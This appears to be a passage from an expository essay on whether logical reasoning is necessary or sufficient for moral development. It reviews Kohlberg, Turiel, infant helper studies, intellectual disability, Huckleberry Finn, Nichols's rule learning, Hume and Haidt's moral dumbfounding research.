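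### Test difficulty and age

Researchers can produce an empty cell unintentionally by choosing an easy logic test and a hard moral one. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people pass the logic test, only 10 pass the moral test, and the two abilities are unrelated. We would expect just one person to pass the moral test and fail the logic test, and about one time in three nobody would.

A larger sample solves this problem, but Piaget's tasks and Kohlberg's interview might still both measure a general skill in explaining oneself, with the interview demanding more of it. If thousands of people took an easy vocabulary test and a hard one, almost nobody would pass only the hard one, because both measure the same thing. That would not show that people need to learn the words on the easy test before they can learn those on the hard test. Rowe's experimenter relied partly on what people said while they handled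 the beam and the liquids, so a fluent talker had an advantage on both measures.

To guard against this, researchers can make the logic test harder and see whether the cell for people with weak logic and high moral stages stays empty. In Rowe's study, it probably doesn't. They also need a sample that includes enough people with weak logic and enough people at high moral stages, which is difficult to find. Young children mostly have weak logic but do not reach Stage 5. Highly educated adults are more likely to reach Stage 5, but few of them lack basic formal operations. Markoulis gave 100 secondary school teachers tests of "postformal" reasoning, which is supposed to go beyond Piaget's last stage.

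Age causes a different problem, because adults score higher than children on tests of both logic and moral reasoning. Suppose 20 of 100 children pass a logic test and 10 pass a moral test, while 80 of 100 adults pass the logic test and 40 pass the moral test. If the two abilities are unrelated within each group, 2 children and 32 adults will pass both tests. When a researcher combines the groups, 68% of those who passed the moral test will also have passed the logic test, compared with 44% of those who failed it. Logic will seem to help with moral reasoning, although it makes no difference within either group.

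Brooks-Walsh and Sullivan (1973), in *The Relationship Between Moral Judgment, Causal Reasoning and General Reasoning*, linked the age-related rise in children's moral scores to broader growth in their thinking. Murphy and Wells, in *Values Development in an Elementary School Guidance Program*, found that moral reasoning and perspective-taking increased with age and developed in parallel. Kohlberg thought perspective-taking was a precondition for moral reasoning, but we would also expect parallel growth if the two simply matured together.

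Researchers can control for age by comparing people of similar age. Rowe's participants were all young adults, so age probably explains little of his result. But people of similar age also tend to be at similar logical levels, so these comparisons may leave too little variation in logical level to study.

### Trying to move people up a stage

Training studies give better evidence about causes. Suppose all the teenagers in a class reason at Stage 3, but only half have the logical ability that Kohlberg thought Stage 4 requires. A teacher spends several weeks presenting Stage 4 arguments to the whole class. If logic limits moral development, only the half with that ability should move up.

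According to Czyżowska, attempts to stimulate moral development worked only with people who had already reached the logical level required for the next moral stage. As evidence, she cites doctoral theses by Anne Colby (1973) and Barry Fritz (1974), and a study of the effectiveness of moral education by David Faust and Jack Arbuthnot (1978).

Lawrence Walker and Boyd Richards published a similar experiment in 1979. Czyżowska says they found that people need the beginnings of formal operations to reach Stage 3. But other summaries say the experiment tried to move people from Stage 3 to Stage 4, which requires more advanced logic in Kohlberg's scheme. In 1980 Walker studied perspective-taking as well as logic, and reported that children moved up to Stage 3 only if they had both abilities that Kohlberg's scheme requires for it.

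These experiments also count against the sufficiency thesis, because the people who advanced already had the necessary logic before the training began but still reasoned at the lower moral stage.

One weakness in the evidence for necessity is that the researchers could decide who received moral training but not who was good at logic. Participants with stronger logic may also have been older, more interested or quicker to learn. If so, they might have learned more from any course. A better experiment would first teach logic to a random half of the participants and then give everyone the same moral training. If the group that was taught logic advanced further, other differences between the groups would be a much less likely explanation.

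Training studies can also distinguish a specific logical requirement from general quickness. A quick learner should do better at every stage, whereas Kohlberg's scheme predicts that people with only the beginnings of formal operations will respond to training for Stage 3 but not to training for Stage 4. If the summaries that disagree with Czyżowska are right, Walker's two studies together tested both halves of this prediction.

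The training results support the view that general reasoning ability limits how far people can advance in moral development, at least in the middle stages. The limit at Stage 5 is less certain, since few people reach that stage and Rowe's results do not fit the pairing of logical and moral stages. Even if there is a limit, it might be lower than Kohlberg thought, or depend on a more general ability than the operations he listed.

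### What some good logicians lack

About three-quarters of Rowe's formal reasoners had not reached the postconventional level. He suspected that the difference between them and the rest had to do with identity. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson had argued that many adolescents go through a crisis in which they question the beliefs and plans they grew up with. James Marcia, who supervised Rowe's thesis, had developed an interview to find out whether people have been through such a period and whether they have since settled on a career and a set of beliefs.

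Three of Rowe's participants had questioned their beliefs and then committed themselves, and all three reasoned postconventionally. About half of the whole sample had some formal operations but had never questioned their beliefs in this way. They could consider alternatives in a laboratory task but had not seriously considered any for their own lives.

Marvin Podd had earlier found a similar connection in a study of 112 male undergraduates. Students who had adopted their parents' values without questioning them tended not to be postconventional. Cauble found no significant relationship in 1975, but Rowe objected that she had not kept Marcia's categories separate.

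This may be part of what turns logical ability into moral growth, but the evidence comes from only three people. The two measures also overlap. Treating one's own upbringing as one possibility among many is already close to Stage 5 reasoning, so someone who does it would be expected to score well on both.

Moral development also depends on other people, and not only on the arguments they offer. The thesis *Moral climate and the development of moral reasoning* (1995) describes discussions between pairs of young offenders. In some pairs, the person who reasoned at the higher stage had lower status among his peers. Participants advanced only when their partner was ahead of them in both reasoning and status, and not always then. If they had been responding only to the quality of the argument, their partner's status should not have mattered. The result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Piaget's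 emphasis on equality between children, although the thesis presents it as consistent with his ideas about peers.

Practice in seeing things from other people's points of view is harder to assess. Kohlberg considered it essential, but in Murphy and Wells's study a school counsellor used role-playing with pupils and found no evidence that it affected their moral reasoning or perspective-taking. Murphy and Wells called for more valid measures, so perhaps the tests missed a small improvement. It may also be that children learn much less from a few sessions of role-playing than from years of real arguments with other people.

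### Intelligence

Intelligence tests measure something broader than Piaget's operations. Many researchers have found that gifted pupils, usually adolescents, score higher than their classmates on Kohlberg's interview or the DIT. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, mention one study in which gifted high school students scored nearly as high as college students.

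They also point out that the gifted pupils in this research often came from summer camps and similar programmes, which mostly select children by asking teachers to nominate them. A child's family background and conscientiousness influence teachers' nominations, and many of the researchers never measured intelligence. The gifted pupils' moral advantage might therefore have come from having educated parents or from trying hard.

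Beißert and Hasselhorn avoided this by testing intelligence directly. They studied 129 German children aged six to eight, about half of them from programmes for gifted children. The children took a non-verbal test of finding patterns and relationships in figures, and their scores ranged from 82 to 145. They also heard four stories, in which a child steals sweets, hides someone's property, refuses to share or picks on somebody. For each story, they said whether the act was wrong and why, and how they would feel if they had done it.

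All the children said that all the acts were wrong. Most gave moral reasons, such as fairness or the harm to the victim, and intelligence made no significant difference to how often they did so. Intelligence also did not predict moral motivation, which Beißert and Hasselhorn measured by whether children expected to feel bad about the act for moral reasons. The correlation was 0.04. With a sample of this size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.14 and 0.21, which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

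Intelligence may matter more for older people, or for harder questions. The children had to explain why stealing sweets is wrong, which is easier than judging whether a husband may break the law to save his wife. Their moral scores also varied little with age, so the scores may not have reflected whatever was developing between six and eight. Beißert and Hasselhorn suggest that children could need only a fairly low level of intelligence to handle everyday moral situations, and that more makes no difference above that threshold. Their study could not test this, because the children's average intelligence score was about 118 and few would have fallen below such a threshold.

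A threshold would make intelligence necessary for moral development, but only at a level nearly every schoolchild reaches. A gifted eight-year-old would then have no moral advantage over an average one, although the sufficiency thesis would suggest otherwise if "rational" meant "intelligent".

The evidence on this question is thin. The systematic review *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* found only 11 eligible studies on moral development and general intelligence, and no meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones). Several of the 11 suggested that cognitive abilities play a part in moral development, but at least one found no correlation.

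### Does the DIT measure verbal ability?

Adolescents' advantage on the DIT may reflect the design of the test more than their morals, since doing well requires understanding some rather abstract statements. Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow argued in 1995 that the DIT does not measure anything distinct from verbal ability. If so, a correlation between DIT scores and intelligence would show only that two tests of verbal ability are correlated.

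In a 1999 reply, Stephen Thoma and colleagues, including Rest, accepted that verbal ability and DIT scores are related, but argued that the scores still provide information of their own when researchers hold verbal ability constant. For example, the scores help predict people's views on controversial public issues. Holding verbal ability constant is a reasonable way to settle the matter, because two correlated measures can each provide information that the other doesn't.

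The reply shows that the DIT measures something besides verbal ability, but not necessarily moral maturity, since political outlook could also affect which statements people choose. Thoma and colleagues argued that DIT scores don't just reflect political attitudes either.

Studies may disagree about the role of intelligence partly because they use different moral problems. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) distinguish "macromorality", which concerns a society's laws and institutions, from "micromorality", which concerns how people treat one another face to face. They think theories like Kohlberg's are most useful for macromorality. Working out what a fair legal system would look like takes some abstract thought, so intelligent people may well have an advantage there. Beißert and Hasselhorn found no such advantage with their stories about sweets and bullying,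 which belong to micromorality.

On this view, advanced reasoning may be necessary for one part of morality but not for another. Clara might need formal operations to explain why a society depends on honest accounts, but not to see that losing the money would upset her client.

### Education

Education is more closely related to DIT scores than almost anything else. Rest and his colleagues estimated that it accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in large samples ranging from junior high school pupils to people with doctorates. These samples exaggerate the influence of schooling itself, because the pupils are also much younger than the people with doctorates, and because people who read well tend to stay in education longer. Still, students' DIT scores typically rise during college, when age makes less difference than it does in childhood.

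A defender of the sufficiency thesis might say that education improves moral reasoning by improving reasoning in general. But college also brings students into contact with strangers who disagree with them, which Kohlberg would expect to help. It also teaches students to talk in terms of principles, so they may learn to recognise principled language without thinking any differently. In that case, they should gain more on the DIT than in Kohlberg's interview.

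Medical students are good at reasoning and spend years on demanding intellectual work, so if better reasoning were enough for moral development, their moral scores should keep rising. Yet *The failure of medical education to develop moral reasoning in medical students* reports a lack of growth. Kohlberg could explain this, since a student can learn to diagnose a rare disease without having to revise a moral judgement.

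## Moral understanding without advanced reasoning

Researchers who tested whether logic limits moral development mostly studied teenagers and students, few of whom lack basic logic. Young children and adults with intellectual disabilities are a harder test of the precondition thesis. If they understand right and wrong, at least some moral understanding does not depend on the logical operations Piaget described.

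### Hitting and pyjamas

Piaget and Kohlberg believed that a child of three or four sees every rule as an order from adults, and only later learns to separate moral rules from the rest. Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, suspected that children make this distinction from early on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, he held that moral rules concern harm, justice or rights. Conventional rules, such as the rule that pupils raise a hand before speaking, help a group coordinate and could easily have been different.

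To test this, a researcher might tell a child about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, and ask whether that was wrong and why. The researcher then asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, if the head teacher said it was all right, or if it happened at a school in another country. The researcher asks the same questions about a boy who wears pyjamas to school. If the child thinks an act is wrong whatever the rules are and wherever it happens, the researcher classifies her judgement as moral. If she thinks a teacher could make it acceptable and that other schools may differ, the researcher classifies it as conventional. Turiel took these criteria from philosophers, including Gewirth, who held that nobody can escape a moral obligation by pointing to the practices of an institution.

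By their fourth birthday, most children said that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts, but that calling the teacher by her first name would be fine if she didn't mind. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in this tradition. Children also act on the distinction. According to *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, three-year-olds enforce moral rules on everybody but conventional rules only on members of their own group. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on how well a small child copes with an interview.

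Not every study finds that children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. *No Fair!*, which examined how children judge unfair sharing, found that most children said moral, conventional and fairness violations would all still be wrong if a teacher allowed them. These answers don't show that the children make the distinction, but perhaps they found it hard to imagine a teacher permitting such things. An earlier study of four-year-olds had the same result, so it is probably not a fluke, but far more studies have found the distinction.

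Other critics question what the test measures. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that people in many non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral than Turiel's definition allows. A child may also call hitting wrong everywhere only because she has never been anywhere that permits it. Turiel proposed that she sees the victim get hurt and works out for herself that the act was wrong. That is a kind of reasoning, so his findings suggest that children can become moral through very simple reasoning, not that they do so without reason.

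### What remains of Kohlberg's first stages

According to Kohlberg, a child at Stage 1 thinks that hitting is wrong because adults punish it. If she still calls it wrong when adults permit it, and explains that it hurts, then Kohlberg has misdescribed her, and she is using an idea of other people's welfare several years before she reaches concrete operations.

Strictly speaking, the precondition thesis still holds. Kohlberg claimed that each stage from Stage 2 up requires a certain level of logic, and a four-year-old who condemns hitting has not reached Stage 2. But his account also suggests that a child without concrete operations has little moral understanding for logic to build on, and this now looks wrong.

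Defenders of Kohlberg can say that Turiel's questions are too easy. Pushing someone off a swing hurts the victim and helps nobody, whereas Heinz has to choose between his wife's life and the law. A child may know that stealing and letting someone die are both bad but have no way to decide between them. *Recovering the role of reasoning in moral education* (Nucci, 2016) supports this reply, although Nucci is a critic of Kohlberg. It describes children of about 8 to 10 as making straightforward judgements about harm and helping. At 12 to 14 they see that a case can be ambiguous but cannot resolve it consistently, and at 15 to 17 they can weigh the considerations and reach a clear answer. Formal operations develop over roughly the same years.

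A second reply is that small children's reasons are shallow. John Gibbs, who revised Kohlberg's stages, thinks that young children focus on whatever is most striking about a situation. A child who says "because it hurts" may be doing only that, or repeating something a parent has said many times. This could be true of any single answer, but it doesn't explain why the same child stops objecting to first names as soon as the teacher agrees to them.

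Both replies defend the later stages by giving up the claim that children start with nothing but obedience. Nucci also wants to revise the top of the scale. He thinks that structural change in moral thinking probably ends with adolescence, and that postconventional reasoning is a willingness to judge society's conventions by moral standards, which any normally developing adult could acquire. If so, the few adults who score at Stage 5 use the same kind of logic as other adults but apply it to a wider range of questions.

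### Babies and helpful puppets

Some psychologists think moral understanding begins long before children can answer questions. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a character who tried and failed to climb a steep hill. A second character pushed the climber up and a third pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either the helper or the one who pushed the climber down, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

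Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced happily after reaching the top, and suggested that babies simply liked whichever character went with the bouncing. In their own version of the experiment, babies chose the hinderer if the climber bounced at the bottom. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, separated the two explanations by varying the bouncing and the direction of the climber's gaze. Babies preferred the helper when the climber looked towards the top of the hill, which made its goal clear, and bouncing did not drive their choice.

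Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference at all. Hamlin and Wynn had reported in 2011 that 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that helped another puppet open a box. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried twice to replicate this and failed both times, although one attempt followed the original method as closely as they could. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill show with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

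The largest test is Lucca, Yuen and colleagues' *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), which Hamlin co-authored. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and 567 completed the procedure well enough to be included in the analysis. Some infants saw the hill show, while others saw characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, helping and hindering nobody. Of the infants who saw the hill show, 49% reached for the helper. Of those who saw the lifeless object, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance. A sample this large would almost certainly have revealed a preference as strong as the one reported in 2007.

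The hill show may be a poor way to bring out the preference. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants a bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always rolled the ball back and another always ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for about 10 seconds on average compared with about 7 for the other. The paper also cites meta-analyses that found an overall preference for helpers even with several of the failures included. But the sample was small, and babies can look longer at something without liking it. The safest conclusion is that some infants favour helpers in some shows, and the effect is much weaker than the first results suggested.

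Even a strong preference would not be a moral judgement. Most people would rather sit next to a cheerful colleague than a gloomy one, without thinking that the gloomy one has done anything wrong. To judge that the rabbit acted wrongly, a baby would have to think, in some form, that it should have given the ball back. She would also have to apply this standard to each act, even when the actor is usually nice. Woo and colleagues found no sign that infants judge each act this way. When a rabbit helped four times and then took the ball, or did the reverse, the infants did not look reliably longer at the change. When the inconsistent act came first, 35 of 69 infants looked more at the rabbit that had helped more often, about what chance would produce.

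In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*, Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) therefore treat these preferences, and newborns' crying when they hear another baby cry, as precursors of morality. They think morality itself begins around the third birthday, when children protest if a puppet destroys someone's property, feel guilty about their own misbehaviour and give reasons for their judgements. A three-year-old still has very little of the logic that Kohlberg's scheme requires, so his critics can make their case without the evidence from babies.

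### People with intellectual disabilities

Children will learn to reason more logically in time, and one could see their early judgements as the first signs of that ability. Many adults with intellectual disabilities, however, will never reach formal operations. Clinicians diagnose an intellectual disability when a person has had serious difficulty since childhood both with reasoning and learning (usually an IQ below about 70) and with everyday skills such as handling money.

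In 2010, Peter Langdon, Isabel Clare and Glynis Murphy reviewed the research on moral reasoning in people with intellectual disabilities. Participants with disabilities generally reasoned at lower stages than others their age, but the difference tended to shrink or disappear when researchers compared them with people of similar intellectual ability. Kohlberg would expect this, but we would also expect it if the tests of moral reasoning and intelligence both depended on verbal ability.

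In 2011 Langdon and colleagues compared the moral reasoning of 80 men, with and without intellectual disabilities and with and without a history of offending. Among the men with disabilities, the offenders gave more mature moral reasons than the non-offenders. Langdon, Clare and Murphy suggested that a man who has moved from obedience at Stage 1 to self-interest at Stage 2 may be more likely to break the law than someone at Stage 1 or Stage 3. The groups were small, and men with more severe disabilities often live under close supervision, which limits their opportunities for crime. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that decent conduct requires advanced moral reasoning.

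Kindness may not require advanced reasoning either. Connie Kasari and colleagues studied how children with Down syndrome respond when an adult pretends to be hurt. These children offered more comfort than other children of the same mental age. They did less well when asked about the feelings of characters in stories, so a test that used only the stories would have underestimated them.

Philosophers disagree about whether people with intellectual disabilities are moral agents. If agency requires the ability to test one's maxims as Kant described, many of them do not qualify, and nor do many other adults. The United States Supreme Court took a middle position in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), when it banned the execution of offenders with intellectual disabilities. The court accepted that these offenders often know right from wrong and can stand trial, but held that they are less blameworthy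 because they find it harder to reason logically, learn from experience and control their impulses.

David Shoemaker argues that adults with mild intellectual disabilities clearly belong to the moral community. When someone tells them "you hurt me", they can usually understand the complaint, care about it and feel sorry. He thinks this capacity matters more than skill in abstract reasoning for being answerable to other people. His argument works best for harms that a person can see or easily picture. Someone who fully understands why she shouldn't hit her flatmate may have no idea why signing a false benefit claim is wrong, and it would be unfair to blame her equally for both. She is a moral agent in one area of life but only partly one in another. People with profound intellectual disabilities, who may have no language, are probably not moral agents in any area, though other people can still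 wrong them.

### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

Children who object to hitting even when the rules allow it often grow up to accept cruel institutions. Nucci asks how white children raised by African nannies could become slave holders. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a boy brought up to accept slavery cannot bring himself to act on what he was taught.

Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from Miss Watson. Jim is property under the law, and Huck's conscience tells him that he is helping to rob a woman who never harmed him. He decides to report Jim and sets off in a canoe. Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim has ever had. When two armed men stop the canoe and ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck can't do it. He says the man is white, then lets them believe there is smallpox on board so they won't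 look. Afterwards he feels ashamed of his weakness. He never concludes that slavery is wrong. He decides that since he feels bad whichever way he acts, he will stop bothering about right and wrong.

Jonathan Bennett discussed the episode in a 1974 essay, *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*. He pointed out that all the arguments Huck can think of, based on the principles he holds, favor handing Jim over. Huck's only reason not to is sympathy, which he can't defend. Bennett thought it was good that Huck followed his feelings over his moral reasoning, and concluded that we should check our principles against our sympathies, because the principles may be bad.

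Nomy Arpaly thinks this gives Huck too little credit. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that people can act for good reasons without knowing that the reasons are good. Over weeks on the raft, Huck has seen that Jim hopes, worries and misses his family much as anyone would. He has never concluded that Jim is a person with the same claims as himself, but he has begun to treat him as one. If that is why Huck can't betray Jim, he is moved by what makes betrayal wrong. Arpaly concludes that Huck deserves moral praise, even though he disapproves of what he does.

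One reply is that Huck was lucky that his sympathy favoured the right act, since sympathy can just as easily lead someone to hide a guilty friend from the police. Kant made a similar point about people who help others only because they enjoy it. Paulina Sliwa argues that an act has moral worth only if the person knows it is right, and Huck believes his act is wrong. Zoë Johnson King argues that someone who responds to the features that make an act right, without realising that those features make it right, has done the right thing by accident.

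Whether Huck did the right thing only by luck depends partly on what he would have done if the details had been different. If he would have handed over any runaway who wasn't his friend, he was responding to friendship rather than to what slavery does to people. The evidence in the novel is mixed. Huck's sympathy extends beyond his friends, since he tries to get help for a gang of murderers trapped on a sinking steamboat and pities two swindlers when a mob tars and feathers them, even though they have sold Jim. But when he invents a story about a steamboat accident, he says that nobody was hurt and that it only killed a black man. He may just be saying what his listener expects to hear, or he may still half believe that a black man's death doesn't count.

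Arpaly seems right that Huck's act was more than an accident, since it came from a fairly steady sensitivity to other people's suffering, but her critics seem right that he lacks something important. He can't explain to others why Jim should be free, or apply the lesson to people he has never met, and a persuasive enough preacher might talk him out of it. In the terms used for Daniel and Clara, Huck responds to a moral reason but his moral judgement is bad. That counts against the claim that good moral reasoning is necessary for responding to moral reasons. It doesn't show that a being with no ability to reason could do what Huck did, because he had to understand what the men wanted and invent a lie that would frighten them off.

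### Learning a rule from three examples

In *Sentimental Rules*, Shaun Nichols argued that moral judgement depends on rules and feelings. He later asked how children learn the rules. Adults rarely explain exactly what a rule covers, yet most people come to think, for example, that causing harm is worse than letting it happen. Some philosophers and psychologists concluded that such distinctions must be innate, because children hear too little to learn them. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols argues that children can infer these distinctions from a few examples, and that their inferences are statistically sound.

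A newcomer to a nursery might consider two versions of its rule about toys on the stairs. The narrow rule forbids *putting* a toy there, while the wide rule also forbids *leaving* a toy there if somebody else dropped it. There are ten ways to break the wide rule, and only four involve putting a toy on the stairs. The newcomer at first thinks the two rules are equally likely. She then sees the teacher correct three children, each of whom had put a toy there.

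If the teacher's corrections are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each example had a one in four chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a one in ten chance under the wide rule. Each example therefore favours the narrow rule by a factor of 2.5, and three examples together favour it by 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 15.6.

| Examples seen, all of putting | Probability of the narrow rule | Probability of the wide rule |
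|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |

The wide rule fits everything she has seen, but if it were the real one, it would be a strange coincidence that nobody had yet got into trouble for leaving a toy. A single correction of that kind would rule out the narrow rule. Nichols and his colleagues found that parents' corrections of small children are almost always about something the child did. If children learn many rules that forbid only what people do, this could explain why they come to treat doing harm as worse than allowing it.

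The inference depends on the assumption about sampling. Perhaps the teacher would object to both kinds of act, but nobody happened to walk past a toy that week. In that case, her corrections reflect what the children did rather than what the rule covers, so the newcomer should still think the two rules equally likely.

It is also uncertain when children begin to reason like this. Much of the evidence comes from adults who learned made-up rules in experiments. In 2023, Scott Partington, Nichols and Tamar Kushnir tested 120 children aged five to eight. The children saw members of an unfamiliar group break a new rule, and had to say whether the rule also applied to another group. Seven- and eight-year-olds used the statistical evidence to decide. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone, whatever the evidence. Yet children distinguish hitting from wearing pyjamas at three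 or four, so they may first learn the difference in some other way.

If Nichols is right, a defender of reason could say that small children, people with intellectual disabilities and even Huck all depend on rationality, because they learned their rules by responding sensibly to evidence. But Kohlberg means something else by "rational". A child can be good at this kind of learning without knowing it, and years before she can work systematically through the possibilities in a chemistry problem. This capacity may well be necessary for moral development, but children probably use much the same capacity to learn what the word "dog" covers. It would then be only a background condition, like memory, and would not support Kohlberg's thesis.

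Sound learning also doesn't guarantee good rules. Everyone Huck knew, including the people he respected, treated helping a runaway as theft, so he reasonably inferred that it was wrong.

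## Whether emotion, not reasoning, produces moral judgement

Huckleberry Finn's feelings oppose his moral judgement, but the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought moral judgement itself comes from feeling. If Hume was right, the growth in reasoning that Piaget and Kohlberg described may change how people defend their moral views more than it changes what causes those views.

### Hume's argument

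In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued roughly as follows.

1. Moral judgements move people to act.
2. Reason alone never moves anyone to act.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

Hume supported premise 2 by describing what reason does. It compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers facts, especially about causes and effects. Daniel can calculate how much his client overpaid and predict how she would feel if she found out, but neither gives him a motive until he cares about something. If he wants to be rich, he can use the figures to hide the money, though he could also use them to return the right amount if he cared about the client. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", though he later described it more respectfully as their assistant.

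Rationalists such as Kant and Nagel deny premise 2. On Nagel's account, Daniel can see that he will have a reason to be awake at four tomorrow, and this alone can move him to set an alarm tonight. A follower of Hume will answer that Daniel sets it because he wants to catch his flight. Hume also thought that some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason. This answer is hard to refute, but if anything that moves a person counts as a passion for that reason alone, premise 2 is true by definition and gives no information about psychology.

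Other philosophers reject premise 1. They think a moral judgement moves only people who also want to do what is right. Reason could then produce the judgement by itself, and the desire would supply the motive.

If both premises are true, the conclusion counts against the sufficiency thesis, at least if becoming moral includes acting morally. But it is compatible with Kohlberg's claim that moral stages require logical stages, and we can't infer from it what happens in Clara's mind when she hears about a fraud.

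### Haidt's model

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argues that people usually reach a moral judgement by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. An intuition, in his sense, is a judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of having worked it out. He reserves "reasoning" for thinking that has steps, at least some of them conscious. He counts both as forms of cognition, so his claim is not simply that emotion, rather than thought, produces moral judgement.

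His social intuitionist model has six links. Suppose Clara hears what Daniel did and discusses it with her friend Tom.

| Link | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intuitive judgement | An intuition produces a judgement | Clara at once thinks the fraud is disgraceful |
| 2. Post hoc reasoning | She looks for arguments to support it | She reflects that clients have to trust accountants |
| 3. Reasoned persuasion | Her arguments give someone else a new intuition | She asks Tom to imagine that it was his mother's money, and he winces |
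| 4. Social persuasion | Someone adopts her judgement without any argument | Another friend condemns Daniel because Clara does |
| 5. Reasoned judgement | Conscious argument overrides her intuition | She wants him jailed but works out that this would be excessive |
| 6. Private reflection | Taking another point of view gives her a new intuition | She pictures Daniel's children and feels less severe |

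Haidt thinks the first four links in his model account for most moral judgement. He argues that people rarely change their own minds by reasoning alone unless their first intuition is weak and they have the time and attention to think. In his view, reasoning affects moral judgement mainly through conversation, by changing what the listener feels.

Kohlberg wrote that "the moral force in personality is cognitive". Haidt suspects that Kohlberg's interview misled him, because a stranger who challenges every answer forces people to reason far more than they normally would. If so, a person's moral stage mostly describes how she defends her verdicts (link 2). The precondition thesis could still be true, but it would explain less about why people approve or disapprove of things.

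Part of this disagreement is about what "judgement" means. Haidt means an evaluation of an act or a person by the standards that a culture considers obligatory, while Kohlberg was interested in the reasons people give for the evaluation. Even if a four-year-old and a judge both condemn a theft because of a flash of disapproval, logical development could still explain why only the judge can say what theft does to a society.

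Haidt acknowledges that much of his evidence is not about morality, and he presents his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. For example, people form lasting impressions of strangers within seconds, and students with strong views on the death penalty accept research that supports their views but criticize research that doesn't. In a study of moral judgement, Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. How much an act would bother people predicted their judgement better than whether they thought it did harm.

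Haidt's finding is a correlation, so people may be bothered by an act because they think it is wrong, rather than the other way around. Haidt raised a similar objection when Turiel found that people's views on abortion matched their beliefs about when life begins. He argued that the views might have caused the beliefs.

### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for the model comes from a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex while on holiday in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, and it brings them closer. Haidt and two colleagues read the story to 31 students in 2000. Whenever a student gave a reason for condemning the pair, such as the risk of pregnancy or harm, the interviewer pointed out that it did not apply. At first 20% said the act was acceptable, and by the end 32% did. Many of the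 others said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding and takes it to show that the judgement never depended on the reasons.

The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* cite a finding that when people had to do another mental task while they made moral judgements, more of them were dumbfounded, but their judgements stayed the same. Haidt would expect this if people need conscious thought to find reasons but not to reach a verdict.

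Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the interviewer had talked the students out of mentioning reasons they did have. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. These students found it credible that the pair would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

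They then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer told almost all of these 21 that "no harm has occurred or will occur". None changed their verdict, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standards they were dumbfounded. Yet when asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. Most of those asked about this inconsistency said they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or thought they had to answer as if the story were true.

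In a third study, 53 students judged the story and, four weeks later, answered questions about their beliefs. Only 14 both accepted that nothing bad would happen and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it hurts someone. These 14 had no obvious reason to object. The reported percentages imply the following counts.

| | Disapproved | Did not disapprove | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had a reason to object** | 32 | 7 | 39 |
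| **Had no such reason** | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| **Total** | 36 | 17 | 53 |

About 82% of students with a reason to disapprove did so, compared with 29% of those without one. Royzman and colleagues then interviewed the four who disapproved without a reason. One changed her verdict, another changed her view about harmless violations, and a third said he had only meant that society disapproves. That left one of the 53 students dumbfounded. The students' beliefs about the siblings' relationship predicted their verdicts much better than their disgust did.

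McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, make two good objections. First, the final interviews put pressure on the four students to be consistent, and the number dumbfounded before those interviews was clearly above zero. Second, and more importantly, someone who agrees with a reason on a questionnaire may not have based her judgement on it. McHugh and colleagues therefore counted people as having a reason only if they had also mentioned it themselves, and in a second study only if they also applied it consistently to other cases. By these stricter standards, they did find dumbfounding. But the standards may be too strict, since people may base judgements on reasons they can't put into words, just as many follow grammatical rules they can't state.

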